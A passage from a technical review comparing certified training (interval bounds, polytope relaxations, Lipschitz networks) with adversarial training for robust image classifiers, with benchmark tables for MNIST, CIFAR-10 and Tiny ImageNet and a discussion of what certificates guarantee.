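Under l2, adversarial training performed best at every radius in the table, and its lead over the polytope on CIFAR-10 grew from 1.6 to 24.4 percentage points. Under l∞, interval methods performed best on MNIST and at the largest CIFAR-10 radius. Certified training also reduced accuracy on clean images more than adversarial training did. At an l2 radius of 36/255 on CIFAR-10, clean error was about 40% for the polytope and 15 to 16% for adversarial training. On Tiny ImageNet, the gaps reached 35 points in clean error and 20 in robust error.

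De Bartolomeis and colleagues then varied the problem to compare adversarial training with the polytope. They worked partly with artificial data in which each class lies on its own concentric sphere, so they could set the distance between the classes. Bringing the spheres closer together at a fixed l2 radius widened the gap between the two methods to about 30 points in clean error and 35 in robust error.

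In one experiment, the adversary could move only along k random perpendicular directions, which changed the shape of the perturbation set but not its radius. Searching along each line finds the exact worst case, so weak attacks can't explain the results. As k grows, some allowed direction comes closer to the shortest path across the decision boundary. The gap grew with k, reaching 25 points in clean error and 45 in robust error on the spheres, and 15 points in clean error and 5 in robust error on CIFAR-10.

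A larger radius, a smaller distance between the classes and better-aligned directions all increased the number of unstable units during training. That fits the two-unit example, where the polytope is loose only if units can switch. However, the evidence is correlational, and De Bartolomeis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't change the number of unstable units while holding everything else fixed.

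### Why looser bounds often won under l∞

The polytope is tighter than intervals, yet training with intervals often produced better networks under l∞. According to earlier work reported in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, interval training changes the network so that intervals become tighter, much as box training does with the weights of a linear classifier. This explanation adds to De Palma's point about smoothness.

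Under l∞ the input set is already a box, so interval bounds are exact at the input. They become looser in later layers, but training can reduce this, and they are easy to optimise. Under l2, treating units separately ignores the perturbation budget they share, which can loosen the bounds by a factor of √d at the first layer. Training can reduce this too, but only by giving up useful combinations of inputs. This probably explains why the polytope, the tightest relaxation that De Bartolomeis and colleagues tried, generally did best among the relaxations under l2, though their study doesn't test the explanation directly.

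The ranking of the methods depends on the radius as well as the norm. On CIFAR-10, the polytope method beat all the interval methods at l∞ radius 2/255, where fewer units can switch, but was the worst of the four at 8/255.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Improving Certified Robustness* combines both kinds of training for l∞. It first trains a teacher network adversarially, then trains a student of the same design to match the teacher's predictions under attack while lowering an interval bound. The "proved" column shows the share of images for which a verifier confirmed that the student is correct and robust.

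| Dataset and l∞ radius | Clean accuracy, teacher and student | Accuracy under attack, teacher and student | Student, proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.4%, 98.9% | 93.8%, 94.6% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.7%, 79.2% | 72.4%, 68.4% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.6%, 53.7% | 42.0%, 36.7% | 35.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 46.8%, 40.1% | 33.2%, 31.1% | 28.2% |

At radius 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the gap in clean accuracy has narrowed from about 17 points for the polytope in 2023 to 9.5. The gap under attack has narrowed only slightly, from 4.9 points to 4.0. At 8/255, certified training seems to have fallen behind adversarial training. The best interval method was 2.5 points more accurate under attack in 2023, while the student is 5.3 points less accurate. Accuracy under attack rose for both kinds of training, from 32.7% to 36.7% for the certified network and from 30.2% to 42.0% for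 the adversarially trained one. These comparisons are rough because the studies used different networks.

Some reported progress in certified training also comes from better tuning. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tuned old and new interval methods with the same automatic search over settings. At small l∞ radii, newer methods beat the best published results by one or two points in both clean and proved accuracy. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the original interval method was still among the best for some trade-offs between clean and proved accuracy, and they conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled.

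In their main experiments, they chose settings using the test images, as in much earlier work. Every method performed worse when they chose settings using separate images, so published figures for certified training are likely to be somewhat too high.

For l2 perturbations, the largest improvement came from changing the network. Lipschitz networks are built so that no layer increases the l2 norm of a change in its input, so an l2 ball of radius ε around an input stays within a ball of the same radius through to the output. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports a clean accuracy of 81.6% for such a network on CIFAR-10.

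| l2 radius on CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training, 2023, under attack | Outer polytope, 2023, under attack | Lipschitz network, 2025, proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 70.2% | 55.3% | 70.6% |
| 72/255 | 61.4% | 37.0% | 57.2% |

At the smaller radius, the accuracy proved in 2025 matches what adversarial training achieved under attack in 2023, and at the larger radius it comes within about four points. Certified accuracy under l2 has therefore improved a great deal since the comparison by De Bartolomeis and colleagues. The table doesn't show that the gap has closed, because the networks differ and a newer adversarially trained network might do better. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names Lipschitz networks and randomised smoothing as the best certified methods for l2, ahead of relaxations. Randomised smoothing classifies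 many noisy copies of an input and takes a majority vote, and its guarantee holds only with high probability.

The results still depend on the choice of norm. Under an l∞ attack of radius 8/255, the l2 Lipschitz network classified only 21.0% of images correctly, while networks trained with interval bounds for that attack reached about 35%. SortNet, a Lipschitz design suited to l∞, has a proved accuracy of 40.4% at that radius, well above the distilled student's 35.8% and close to the 42.0% that the student's teacher reached under attack. However, SortNet's clean accuracy is only 54.8%.

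### What the guarantee buys

These comparisons favour adversarial training partly because they count an example as robust whenever an attack fails. The true robust accuracy of the distilled CIFAR-10 student at radius 2/255 is between 65.1%, the accuracy proved by the verifier, and 68.4%, the accuracy under attack. The teacher's is at most 72.4%, with no useful lower bound.

*Improving Certified Robustness* lists the teachers' proved accuracy as about zero, because the verifier failed to verify any of the first ten images in each setting within 1,000 seconds per image. Ten failures would be unsurprising even if the verifier could handle a fifth of all images, so they are weak evidence for a figure of zero. They do show that the guarantee takes a lot of computation to obtain after ordinary adversarial training, if it can be obtained at all.

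Brau and colleagues point out that a certificate proves a prediction stable even if the prediction is wrong. A certified prediction on a new, unlabelled image can therefore still be incorrect. They also note that a linear classifier is trivial to certify but may have margins too small to be useful. For two-class linear classifiers, though, exact l2 training can provide both a better classifier and a guarantee, because it minimises the same worst-case loss that the certificate uses.
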